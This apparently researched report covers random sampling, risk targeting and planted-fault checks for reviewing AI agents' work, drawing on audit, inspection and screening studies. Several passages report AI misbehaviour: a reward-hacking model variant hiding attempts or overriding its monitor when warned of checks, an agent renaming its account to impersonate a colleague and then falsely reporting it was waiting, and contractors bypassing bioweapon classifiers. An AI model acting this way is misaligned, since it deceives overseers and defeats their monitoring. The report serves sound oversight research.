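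From October 2027, states whose payment errors total 6% or more of SNAP benefit dollars must pay part of the cost of the benefits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses the random audits to simulate checks that staff could make before payment. In one version, software ranks cases by risk and reviewers search the riskiest. In another, an AI model compares the documents in each file and flags discrepancies for a reviewer. The simulation assumes that the AI can't flag unreported income, since the file contains no sign of it. In a combined version, reviewers check the AI's flags and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

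Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above 6%, AI flags alone brought 19 below that level, risk ranking alone brought 25, and the combination brought 26. In Massachusetts, the AI ran out of errors it could detect before the state fell below 6%. Risk ranking alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

The costs depend on assumptions about a flagging system that no state has tested. Chohlas-Wood assumed, for instance, that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The more useful result comes from varying the range of errors the AI can detect. AI alone had between 14 and 27 successes, depending on that range, while the combination had between 25 and 27. Ordinary review of unflagged cases protected the states if they misjudged what the AI could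 detect.

That ordinary review followed a risk ranking, so the simulation doesn't show that random selection would have corrected as many errors. Random selection mattered at an earlier stage, because without the monthly sample and its interviews, nobody would know how many errors come from income missing from the files. The simulation also shows that reviewers can miss errors when they read only what a monitor flags. The District of Columbia narrowly missed the target, partly because reviewers who had checked a flag didn't search the rest of that case.

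An agent's transcript can have the same kind of gap. If a customer has moved and the database still holds the old address, an agent may send a parcel there and its transcript will show no mistake. The monitor will miss the error, and so will a reviewer who reads only the transcript. For some of the random sample, reviewers should check what happened outside the transcript, by opening the changed files or asking the customer whether the parcel arrived. If each of these reviews takes half an hour, 20 hours a week is enough for 40 of them, or for 200 six-minute reviews, so an organisation might split the time between the two kinds.

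### The chance of finding a recurring fault

Those 200 short reviews would cover 2% of the week's tasks. The chance of finding a fault this way depends mostly on how often it recurs.

Let f be the share of tasks in the sample and d the catch rate. Reviewers find one occurrence of a fault if the sample includes it and the reviewer notices it, which has a chance of f × d. They miss it with a chance of 1 − f × d. If the fault occurs k times and each occurrence is independent, they miss all of them with a chance of (1 − f × d)^k, so

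chance of finding the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − f × d)^k

With f at 2%, d at 50% and k at 100, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Other values give:

| Share sampled | Catch rate | 10 occurrences | 100 occurrences | 300 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 39% | 8% | 54% | 90% |
| 2% | 13.6% | 3% | 24% | 56% |
| 10% | 39% | 33% | 98% | over 99% |

A fault under the first row's conditions occurs 100 times on average before someone catches it, according to the formula for launch reviews. The table also shows a more than one-in-three chance that it occurs more often than that before anyone catches it. To be 95% sure of finding the fault, an organisation has to wait for about 3/(f × d) occurrences, or 300, which takes more than a year at five occurrences a week.

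A small random sample is a reasonable way to find frequent, minor faults, but it is very unlikely to catch a single disaster. If an agent deletes a customer database once, a 2% sample in which reviewers catch half the faults they see has a 1% chance of revealing it. The customer will probably report the deletion before a reviewer finds it.

Like the launch formula, this one overestimates the chance of finding a fault when reviewers keep missing the same thing. A catch rate of 50% could mean that reviewers notice half the occurrences of every fault, or that they always recognise half of the kinds of fault and never recognise the others. In the second case, the chance of finding a given fault after 100 occurrences drops from 63% to 43%, and it never rises above 50%, however long the organisation waits. Rotating the sample among reviewers with different knowledge then helps more than enlarging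 it.

### A simple inspection game

The faults discussed so far have been accidents. Someone who breaks a rule deliberately will adapt to how inspectors choose what to check. Game theorists study this with inspection games.

Take a contractor who can overbill a company by an amount g. If an inspector catches it, the contractor loses the gain and suffers a penalty L. The inspector audits a share a of invoices and catches a share d of the overbilling in them. Overbilling then brings in, on average,

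(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × L

An honest invoice brings in nothing extra, so overbilling stops paying when

a ≥ g / (d × (g + L))

Suppose the contractor can gain $100 and would lose $1,900 of future work if caught. With a catch rate of 50%, auditing 10% of invoices is enough. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the company has to audit 37%.

The audits must also be hard to predict. If the inspector always checks the first invoice of the month, the contractor will overbill on the second. Auditing every invoice would keep the contractor honest, but the inspector would then find nothing, decide that most of the audits were wasted and cut back, and overbilling would become profitable again. Random selection at about the deterrent rate leaves no invoice that the contractor can safely inflate. For an AI agent, software should decide whether to select each task for review after the task is finished, using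 random numbers that the agent can't see. Checking every tenth task would be predictable, even if the first one were chosen at random.

If the inspector decides each time whether an audit is worth its cost, the two sides reach a point where neither gains by changing, and the contractor overbills just often enough for an audit to break even. If an audit costs $4.50 and catching an overbilled invoice saves $100, that is 9% of invoices. This rate doesn't depend on the penalty, so a harsher penalty leads the inspector to audit less but doesn't reduce overbilling. A company can do better by announcing an audit rate slightly above the level that deters overbilling and keeping to it. But if the policy works, the audits will find no overbilling, and someone will eventually propose cancelling them.

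Officials respond to the risk of an audit. In a field experiment that the economist Benjamin Olken published in 2007, more than 600 Indonesian villages were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In villages chosen at random, officials learned before construction that an audit was certain. Engineers later estimated what each road should have cost. The share of spending they couldn't account for was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. A good deal of money still went missing, and Olken found that more of the jobs on those projects went to officials' relatives. The experiment compared 4% with 100%, so it can't show what a rate of 10% or 20% would have done.

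### Whether an audit can deter an agent

The contractor stays honest because overbilling today would lose them work later. Many agents face no such loss. If an agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, and nothing that happens after an audit affects its choices, L is effectively zero. The deterrent audit rate becomes 1/d, which is 200% at a catch rate of 50%. Even perfect reviewers would have to check every task, and they would be stopping faults directly rather than deterring them.

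*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) works out when this changes. Some personal agents now keep an account, a mailbox and a long-term memory, and their owners can give them more or less computing time and authority depending on their record. In Su's model, such consequences can sustain good work only if the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that weight depends on whether its identity and memory continue. Replacing the agent reduces the weight to zero, while stronger checking lowers the weight required. Su counts a consequence as an incentive only if it affects how the agent decides, and does not claim that agents have feelings about it.

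Whether it does so in real agents is much less certain. In Su's simulation, a full system of rewards, permissions and audits cut the rate at which agents gamed their targets from 33% to 12%, but the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives. An experiment with two real language models found no detectable effect from describing incentives in the prompt. It had 240 runs on 60 tasks and measured success rather than misconduct, so it could have missed a small effect or an effect on misconduct. Still, it doesn't support the idea that mentioning performance reviews in a prompt will make an agent more careful.

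An agent without any memory may still reason during a task about being watched, as some models do in tests before release. This can lead it to behave better or to hide its faults better. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes a model variant that reward hacks, meaning it exploits flaws in how its work is scored. When told that someone would check for this, the variant often tried to hide its attempts or override its monitor. This variant is unusual, and an ordinary agent may react quite differently. But concealment would make audits less effective as well as making behaviour worse. If warnings led an agent to hide its faults so well that the catch rate fell from 50% to 10%, even an agent with as much to lose as the contractor would need an audit rate of 50% instead of 10%.

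Audits can also change an agent through training. If developers use the faults found in random reviews as examples of what to avoid, later versions may commit fewer of them, even if the agent never considers that it might be audited. This doesn't work for faults that reviewers mistake for ordinary work, which could make up a growing share of those that remain. Most deployers don't train the models they use, so they would have to pass their findings to the developer.

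An organisation can test whether possible reviews deter its own agent by telling the agent, in a random half of tasks, that its work may be reviewed, and then comparing fault rates between the two halves. With faults this rare, the comparison would take many thousands of reviews. There is better evidence that random checks deter the people around an agent, such as an employee who gives it forbidden tasks or a vendor who overstates how well it works, because people remember being caught.

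### Tasks outside the sample

All of these calculations assume that every task can enter the sample. The IRS draws its random audits from filed returns, so increasing the number of audits won't help it find people who didn't file. It has to use other data to estimate how much tax non-filers owe but haven't paid, and it has found no sufficiently reliable way to do this for companies. Organisations usually sample an agent's work from a log, and that sample likewise can't include work that was never logged.

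Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in August 2026. It uses automated monitors called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that passes traffic on for review.

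The second failure hid the first because f was zero for these exchanges, so review had no chance of finding a problem in them, whatever the catch rate and however often the problem occurred. Anthropic missed the gap in its February risk assessment because it hadn't considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low.

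The raw transcripts still existed, and Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

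The weakest part of that check is the red-teaming. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors during the period, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would look like everyone else's. By the rule of three, even if 30 transcripts are all clean, up to about 10% of the group could still have a problem, which is more than 30 of the 378. Reading all 378 at six minutes each would have taken about 38 hours.

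In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and cut off the access the same day. thezvi notes that in this case the company could check the logs to see what the contractors had done.

Anthropic concluded from the 133 million exchanges that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Any organisation can look for such issues by comparing its log with an independent record of tasks, such as the model provider's bill. If the bill shows 10,400 tasks and the log has 10,000, someone should find the other 400 before anyone calculates a fault rate. Software can also check whether the monitor ran on each task in a random sample from the independent record. If the monitor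 is off for 1% of tasks, checking 300 has a 95% chance of revealing it and takes none of the reviewers' time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their agents' actions. Such a figure is hard to interpret unless the company also reports what share of all its agents' actions it covers and how the company counted the total.

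## Choosing what to review by risk

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the fault rate, but most of the tasks in it contain no fault. An organisation can use the rest of its review time on tasks that are more likely to contain a fault, or would do more harm if they did. Financial auditors have long worked this way, because they can't check every transaction either.

### The audit risk model

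Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts with a material misstatement in them, meaning an error large enough to mislead someone who relies on the accounts. Auditors split it into three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. Auditors can only estimate the first two. They decide how much audit risk to accept, then use those estimates to work out how low detection risk has to be.

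Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. Warehouse stock is easy to miscount, so she puts its inherent risk at 80%, and she thinks the company's checks would miss half of the errors. Her tests of the stock can have a detection risk of at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. For cash, with an inherent risk of 20% and equally good checks, the limit is 50%. She can therefore test the cash lightly and spend most of her hours on the stock.

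With an agent, inherent risk depends on the agent and the task, control risk depends on permission limits and the automated monitor, and detection risk depends on human review. An auditor can discover a misstatement spread over thousands of entries by checking a sample, but a single harmful action sits in one task, which a sample can miss. Even if a person reviews every task, the detection risk for that action is at least the reviewer's miss rate, which is 61% at the 39% catch rate from *Looks Fine to Me*. Reducing it to 12.5% would take five independent reviewers for each task.

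Reducing the other two factors is usually cheaper. If a better monitor missed 10% of faults instead of half, the acceptable detection risk in the warehouse example would rise to 62.5%, which one reviewer with a 39% catch rate could just achieve. This assumes that the reviewer spots faults the monitor missed as often as any others. Those faults may well be harder for a person to spot too, so the organisation should measure the reviewer's catch rate on them.

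### Sampling by potential harm

In monetary-unit sampling, auditors select individual dollars instead of invoices. They list the invoices with a running total, start at a random dollar, then select further dollars at a fixed interval. They check each invoice that contains a selected dollar. With $2 million of invoices and 200 selections, the interval is $10,000. An invoice for $50 has a 0.5% chance of selection, one for $5,000 has a 50% chance, and any invoice of $10,000 or more is certain to be selected. Because the auditors know these chances, they can still weight the results to estimate the total error.

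The method depends on the recorded value. An invoice recorded as $50 that should have been $50,000 will almost never be selected, so auditors mainly use the method to find overstated amounts. Similarly, an agent might describe deleting a customer database as a clean-up, so a deployer has to weight each action by what the action can do rather than by how the agent describes it.

Money is often a poor measure of what an agent's mistake could cost. A rough substitute combines potential harm, reach and reversibility:

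weight = harm per person × people affected × share of the harm that nobody could undo

The figures below are invented, with one selection for every $2,000 of weight:

| Task | Harm per person | People affected | Share nobody could undo | Weight | Chance of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a meeting in a calendar | $10 | 1 | 10% | $1 | 0.05% |
| Issue a refund | $400 | 1 | 50% | $200 | 10% |
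| Email a mailing list | $1 | 5,000 | 100% | $5,000 | Certain |
| Delete customer records that have a tested backup | $100 | 5,000 | 2% | $10,000 | Certain |

An email to a mailing list looks trivial to a reviewer who thinks of only one recipient. The deletion would have a weight of $500,000 without the backup, so making a backup reduces the risk more than any review could.

These weights measure only how bad a fault would be, so the fault rate, the catch rate and the length of the review still matter. The mailing-list email has 25 times the weight of the refund, but if the agent gets refunds wrong 50 times as often, reviewers should start with the refunds.

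### Neyman's rule

An organisation that sorts tasks into groups has to decide how many reviews each group gets. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. Each group's share of the sample is proportional to

number of tasks in the group × standard deviation within the group

If tasks are either faulty or not and the group's fault rate is p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

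In the running example, suppose again that 500 of the week's 10,000 tasks involve suppliers' invoices and contain 10 of the 20 faults. Their fault rate is 2%, against about 0.1% for the other 9,500 tasks. Neyman's rule gives the invoices 185 of the 1,000 reviews:

| How to divide the reviews | Invoices | Other tasks | Faults stopped, 39% caught | Typical error of the estimated 20 faults, nothing missed |
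|---|---|---|---|---|
| By group size | 50 | 950 | 0.8 | 13 |
| Neyman's rule | 185 | 815 | 1.8 | 11 |
| All invoices first | 500 | 500 | 4.1 | 13 |

Neyman's rule gives the best estimate, but reviewing every invoice stops more than twice as many faults. The rule is weak at catching faults because the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the fault rate. An invoice is 19 times as likely to be faulty as another task, but under the rule it is only about four times as likely to be reviewed. If every task in a group were faulty, the group would get no reviews because it would have no variation, even though reviewers could stop more faults there than anywhere else.

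The rule suits an organisation that wants to report its overall fault rate and already has a rough idea of the rate in each group. If the aim is to stop faults, it's better to start with the group where an hour of review prevents the most harm. In this example, that reduces precision only slightly, because reviewers choose the other 500 tasks at random from the rest.

### Three tests of targeted inspection

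All of this assumes someone can tell which tasks are risky. Inspectors have faced the same problem, and researchers have compared targeted inspections with random or routine ones.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme that used an annual survey to list workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software randomly chose which ones to inspect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. Using about 16,000 entries from the lists for 2001 to 2010, they found that an inspection reduced serious injuries by an average of 2.4, or 9%, over five years.

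Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where injuries would be most common and where an inspection would prevent the most. By their estimate, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The benefits were similar when they trained their models only on data OSHA would have had at the time.

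OSHA never used these models, so the doubling is a calculation from past inspections. The effect of a single inspection is also uncertain. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary from the study's funder, reports that the researchers' pre-planned analysis found only 4% fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces, with a p-value of 0.07. That figure may be too low, because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the control group.

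OSHA was already targeting workplaces by their past injuries, so the gain came from better targeting. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same researchers, explains that a bad record doesn't show that a workplace is dangerous today. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) says that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules, and misses firms that report injuries inaccurately or whose hazards haven't yet hurt anyone badly. A list of an agent's past faults has the same weaknesses, particularly after an update.

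Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

The researchers used the experiment to build a model of the regulator's choices. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In simulations, the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about the plants was poor. The factor of three depends on the model, but the experiment itself shows that doubling inspections can achieve little if they go to the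 wrong plants.

Targeting did much less well in clinical trials. Trial organisers often visit a hospital because of warning signs, called triggers, such as late forms, many unanswered data queries or departures from the trial's protocol. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) tested this approach in three large cancer trials in the TEMPER study, reported in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. Between 2013 and 2016, monitors visited 42 hospitals with high trigger scores and 42 with low scores, matched for number of patients and time in the trial.

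Monitors found at least one new serious problem at 88.1% of the high-scoring hospitals and 81.0% of the low-scoring ones. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.365). Only three triggers were even modestly associated with problems: slow answers to data queries, protocol deviations and the staff's "general concern". Late forms and high recruitment, both common triggers, had no clear value.

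### Why the triggers barely discriminated

In the clinical trials, monitors found a new serious problem at about 85% of all the paired hospital visits, so even perfect targeting could have raised that rate only to 100%, less than a fifth above choosing at random. Targeting can help much more when faults are rare. In the running example, a random 1,000 tasks contain two faults, while a perfect choice of 1,000 would contain all 20. But rare faults also give an organisation few examples from which to learn what a risky task looks like.

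The triggers also had little to do with most of the problems the monitors counted. Over 70% of the serious findings concerned patients' consent, and most of those involved re-consent, such as a hospital's delay in getting new signatures after a minor change to the safety information. An independent committee that didn't know which hospitals had triggered their visits recommended a second analysis without the re-consent findings. In that analysis, monitors found problems at 85.7% of the high-scoring hospitals and 59.5% of the low-scoring ones, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. In the main analysis, they found the most severe problems, called "critical" in the study, at 36% of high-scoring hospitals and 19% of low-scoring ones, but there were too few for a firm conclusion.

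A deployer could make the same mistake by counting every clumsy sentence in an agent's emails as a fault. Such faults would be so common that a score that was quite good at finding leaked customer data would appear useless. The deployer should decide which faults matter before building the score.

Even in the better result, more than half of the hospitals that the triggers would have passed over had serious problems. The organisers learned this only because TEMPER sent monitors to hospitals nobody was worried about. Random reviews similarly cover work that no monitor has flagged.

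### Automated first-pass checks

Most risk scores for agents come from software that checks every task before any person does. The simplest kind is a rule that flags certain commands, such as those that delete files. Rules take little compute, but they miss harmful actions that nobody described in advance. A second AI model can read the action in context and recognise more kinds of harm, but it takes much more compute. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI models safely even if the models may be working against their users, generally assume a fixed amount of trusted human review and use it on the most suspicious outputs.

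*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) combines the two kinds of check. A set of rules, called the gate, checks each action the agent is about to take. Some rules match a single action, while others match a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something outside. If a rule matches, an AI auditor reads the preceding transcript and judges the action before it runs. Another AI model writes and revises the rules and the auditor's instructions, using examples of missed harm and false alarms.

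The researchers tested the system on recorded runs of older AI models doing office tasks. The test set had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones:

| Check | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | AI audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The tuned gate needed about 71% fewer audits than checking every action, but found somewhat fewer of the unsafe runs. The untuned system audited almost three times as many actions as the tuned one and found half as many unsafe runs. Tuning changed the auditor's instructions as well as the rules, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the gate.

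Auditing every action caught ten unsafe runs that were missed when a gate chose which actions to audit. In five, the gate skipped the action that made the run unsafe. Two of those actions were browser clicks, and the transcript recorded the button's number but not its text, so no rule could have identified what the agent clicked. In the other five, the auditor reviewed the actions but underrated their severity.

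The 72.8% should be read with caution because Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal by the AI provider's own safety filter as a flag. The filter sometimes refused to process a transcript, usually because it contained something harmful. Of the tuned system's 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal. If refusals weren't counted, its rate could be as low as 55.6%, and the rate for auditing everything could be as low as 64.2%. It makes sense to treat a refusal as a warning, but one was triggered by a task that asked for screenshots to be taken "silently", which is weak evidence that the filter had detected the actual danger.

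For an organisation with few reviewers, false alarms matter as much as detections. If the rates in the table held in the running example, auditing every action would flag about 16 of the week's 20 faulty tasks and 1,180 sound ones. Reviewers could read only 1,000 of the flagged tasks, including about 14 faulty ones. The tuned gate would flag about 15 faulty tasks and 590 sound ones. Reviewers could read them all, so they would see slightly more faulty tasks than if every action were audited, and they would have nearly 400 reviews left for other work.

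This advantage disappears if the gate raises more false alarms. On another set of runs, used to check the tuning, the tuned gate flagged 24.2% of the safe runs. At that rate, the week would bring about 2,400 false alarms, and 1,000 reviews of flagged tasks would include only six or seven faults. A deployer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own agent's ordinary work before deciding how many flags its reviewers can handle.

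### What a person adds after the flag

A flag marks where something looked wrong, but the fault may have begun much earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors entered in the first 18% of the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

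The runs show what was missing after the flag, but they had no human reviewers, so they can't show how well people would have done. An AI model did the tracing, so individual cases may be wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to somebody else and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it was waiting for a reply. A monitor might well notice the waiting. A person who read the transcript could find the renamed account, restore its original name, and ask why the agent had permission to rename accounts.

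Restarting the agent wouldn't have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Someone has to correct the plan and often also repair what the agent has already done in other systems.

A person may also know whether the user agreed to an action, which Anthropic's monitor often got wrong. A review that ends with only "real problem" or "false alarm" therefore leaves out some of what the reviewer could contribute, and six minutes may be too short to provide it.

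### When a review changes the decision

A human review is useful only if it could change what happens next. It is therefore not always right to choose the tasks with the highest risk scores, or those for which the monitor's assessment is least certain.

Consider an organisation that can either release a task or cancel it. Releasing a faulty task costs $900, and cancelling a sound one costs $100. Without a review, it should cancel any task with more than a 10% chance of a fault. Its reviewer reports a problem in 60% of faulty tasks and 10% of sound ones. For three tasks with different risk scores, the review has these effects:

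| Chance of a fault | Decision without review | Chance if the reviewer finds nothing | Chance if the reviewer reports a problem | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Cancel | 31% | 86% | $0 |
| 8% | Release | 4% | 34% | $34 |
| 1% | Release | 0.4% | 6% | $0 |

The first task is the riskiest and most uncertain, but the organisation should cancel it whatever the reviewer reports. Only the second task is worth the reviewer's time. The organisation would cancel it if the reviewer reported a problem, which would save an average of $43 in harm and cost $9 in sound work cancelled by mistake.

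*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, November 2026) proves a general version of this. The value of asking a person equals the average loss from keeping the original decision after hearing the answer. If no possible answer would change the decision, the value is zero, however much the person knows.

The researchers tested the idea by replaying existing readings of 500 chest X-rays by five radiologists. An AI model estimated the chance of each of five conditions, and different methods chose which images a radiologist would also read. The majority view of the other four radiologists counted as the truth. With a tenth of the images reviewed, the methods gained the following number of points per 100 images, where a correct decision earned one point, or five if it was the more important kind:

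| Which error is worse | Ranked by value of review | Ranked by closeness to the decision threshold | Ranked by the model's uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal | 8.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Missed disease, five times | 10.0 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| False alarm, five times | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When a missed disease and a false alarm were equally bad, ranking by the value of review beat ranking by closeness to the threshold for 24 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, and tied for the other. When a missed disease was worse, the two methods performed almost equally well, and both did clearly better than ranking by uncertainty. When a false alarm was worse, hardly any reviews were worthwhile, because the radiologist's answer almost never changed the decision, even on the images where the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

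An organisation that ranks tasks by the value of reviewing them has to predict how its reviewers will respond to each one, and with 20 faults a week it has little data for that. Ranking by closeness to the threshold needs only a risk score and a judgement of how bad each kind of error is, and it got most of the benefit here. Johnson and colleagues found something similar at OSHA, where predicting the number of injuries worked nearly as well as predicting how many an inspection would prevent.

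The method also depends on what the reviewer can do. Reviewing the task with a 50% chance of a fault might be well worth the time if the reviewer could repair it instead of cancelling it. But when a task would be cancelled anyway and nobody intends to repair it, a review is wasted.

### How much review an agent needs

If an agent's mistakes are easy to identify, people can review less of its work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and its confidence level. Verdicts below a chosen level would go to a clinician, and the rest would be accepted without review.

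The reliability of the whole arrangement is

share released × accuracy of released verdicts + share reviewed × accuracy after review

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. The researchers set each system's confidence level on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, where the evidence had to support a reliability of at least 76%. Review was needed for 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

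Sonnet 5's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. Judging from the figures, about 84% of Sonnet 5's released verdicts were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. At 10,000 tasks a week and six minutes a review, the two systems would differ by 96 hours of review a week, nearly the whole budget in the running example. An organisation that compared only their accuracy would have no reason to expect this difference.

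Across the 16 systems, a system's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its confidence predicted correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five levels of confidence, and the researchers found no level at which they could release some of its verdicts without review and still meet the target, so a clinician had to review all of them. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) likewise finds in simulations that the amount of review needed depends on how a system's scores are spread, and that extra review helps less and less beyond a moderate amount.

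The results for the two systems also depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that human review would produce the right answer 90% of the time. No clinician reviewed the verdicts. By their formula, the chosen arrangement would still meet the target with reviewer accuracy as low as about 68% for Sonnet 5, but GPT-5.4, which sends more of its work to people, would need about 81%.

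## Checking the reviewers with planted faults

How much review an agent needs depends on how often its reviewers are right. Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a figure for this, but an organisation can measure its own by putting known faults into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Why ordinary records don't give the catch rate

Review software can record how many items people approved, how long they took and how sure they were, but these records don't show whether reviewers catch faults. In the running example, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right on 998 of every 1,000 tasks. A reviewer who rejects 2% of tasks may be careful or may just raise many false alarms.

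Review time is only slightly more informative. Very short reviews are a bad sign, because nobody can read a long transcript in four seconds, but long reviews may be no better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment in which making people search longer for rare targets did not reduce misses. Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident in most of the defective code they let through.

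Real faults aren't enough to measure how well reviewers catch faults, because 1,000 random reviews a week include only two, and the organisation hears mainly about the ones reviewers catch. With a planted fault, it knows the right answer in advance. Reid and colleagues recommend adding invented failures and replays of near misses to the approval queue. For a replay, someone takes plenty of time to work out the right answer, then compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal load. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 testers, using one planted fault per person.

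### Threat image projection

The practice of planting faults to check reviewers is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Its best-known use today is threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag.

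*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that airports add false threats to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software had added one. If it had, the screener examines the image again without the false threat, since the bag could also contain a real one. If it hadn't, staff search the bag. A screener who doesn't respond to a false threat in time gets a message that they missed it.

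Screeners of checked luggage don't see the bags themselves, so airports can show them X-rays of entire invented bags, some of them harmless. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that these images also measure false alarms, which matter because a screener who flagged every bag would have a perfect hit rate. Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the share of ordinary bags they flagged ranged from 0% to 19%.

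The scores seem to measure real skill at detecting prohibited items. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners over four years and found that higher scores predicted better results in covert tests, where people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between screeners and the rest from chance. Reaching that reliability required images hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job, which would take about 170 projections per screener by the study's formula.

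It is less clear whether the system helps screeners find real threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

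### Whether planting improves detection

Planted faults make faults less rare, which might raise the catch rate. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported seven attempts to reduce the misses that rarity causes. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, conclude that the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

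In that experiment, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images. Half of the images in the bursts had a target, and people learned after each image whether they were right. Participants then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity hardly changed, so the bursts mainly lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people used the bursts to judge how common targets were overall.

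Two later studies, of newly trained airport screeners and of specialists who read cervical cancer tests, also found that bursts improved sensitivity. However, Chen and Howe note that the benefit wears off within a few dozen searches. Bursts also take up a lot of reviewers' time. Wolfe and colleagues added 400 images to 1,000, and at that rate nearly 30% of reviews would be of planted work.

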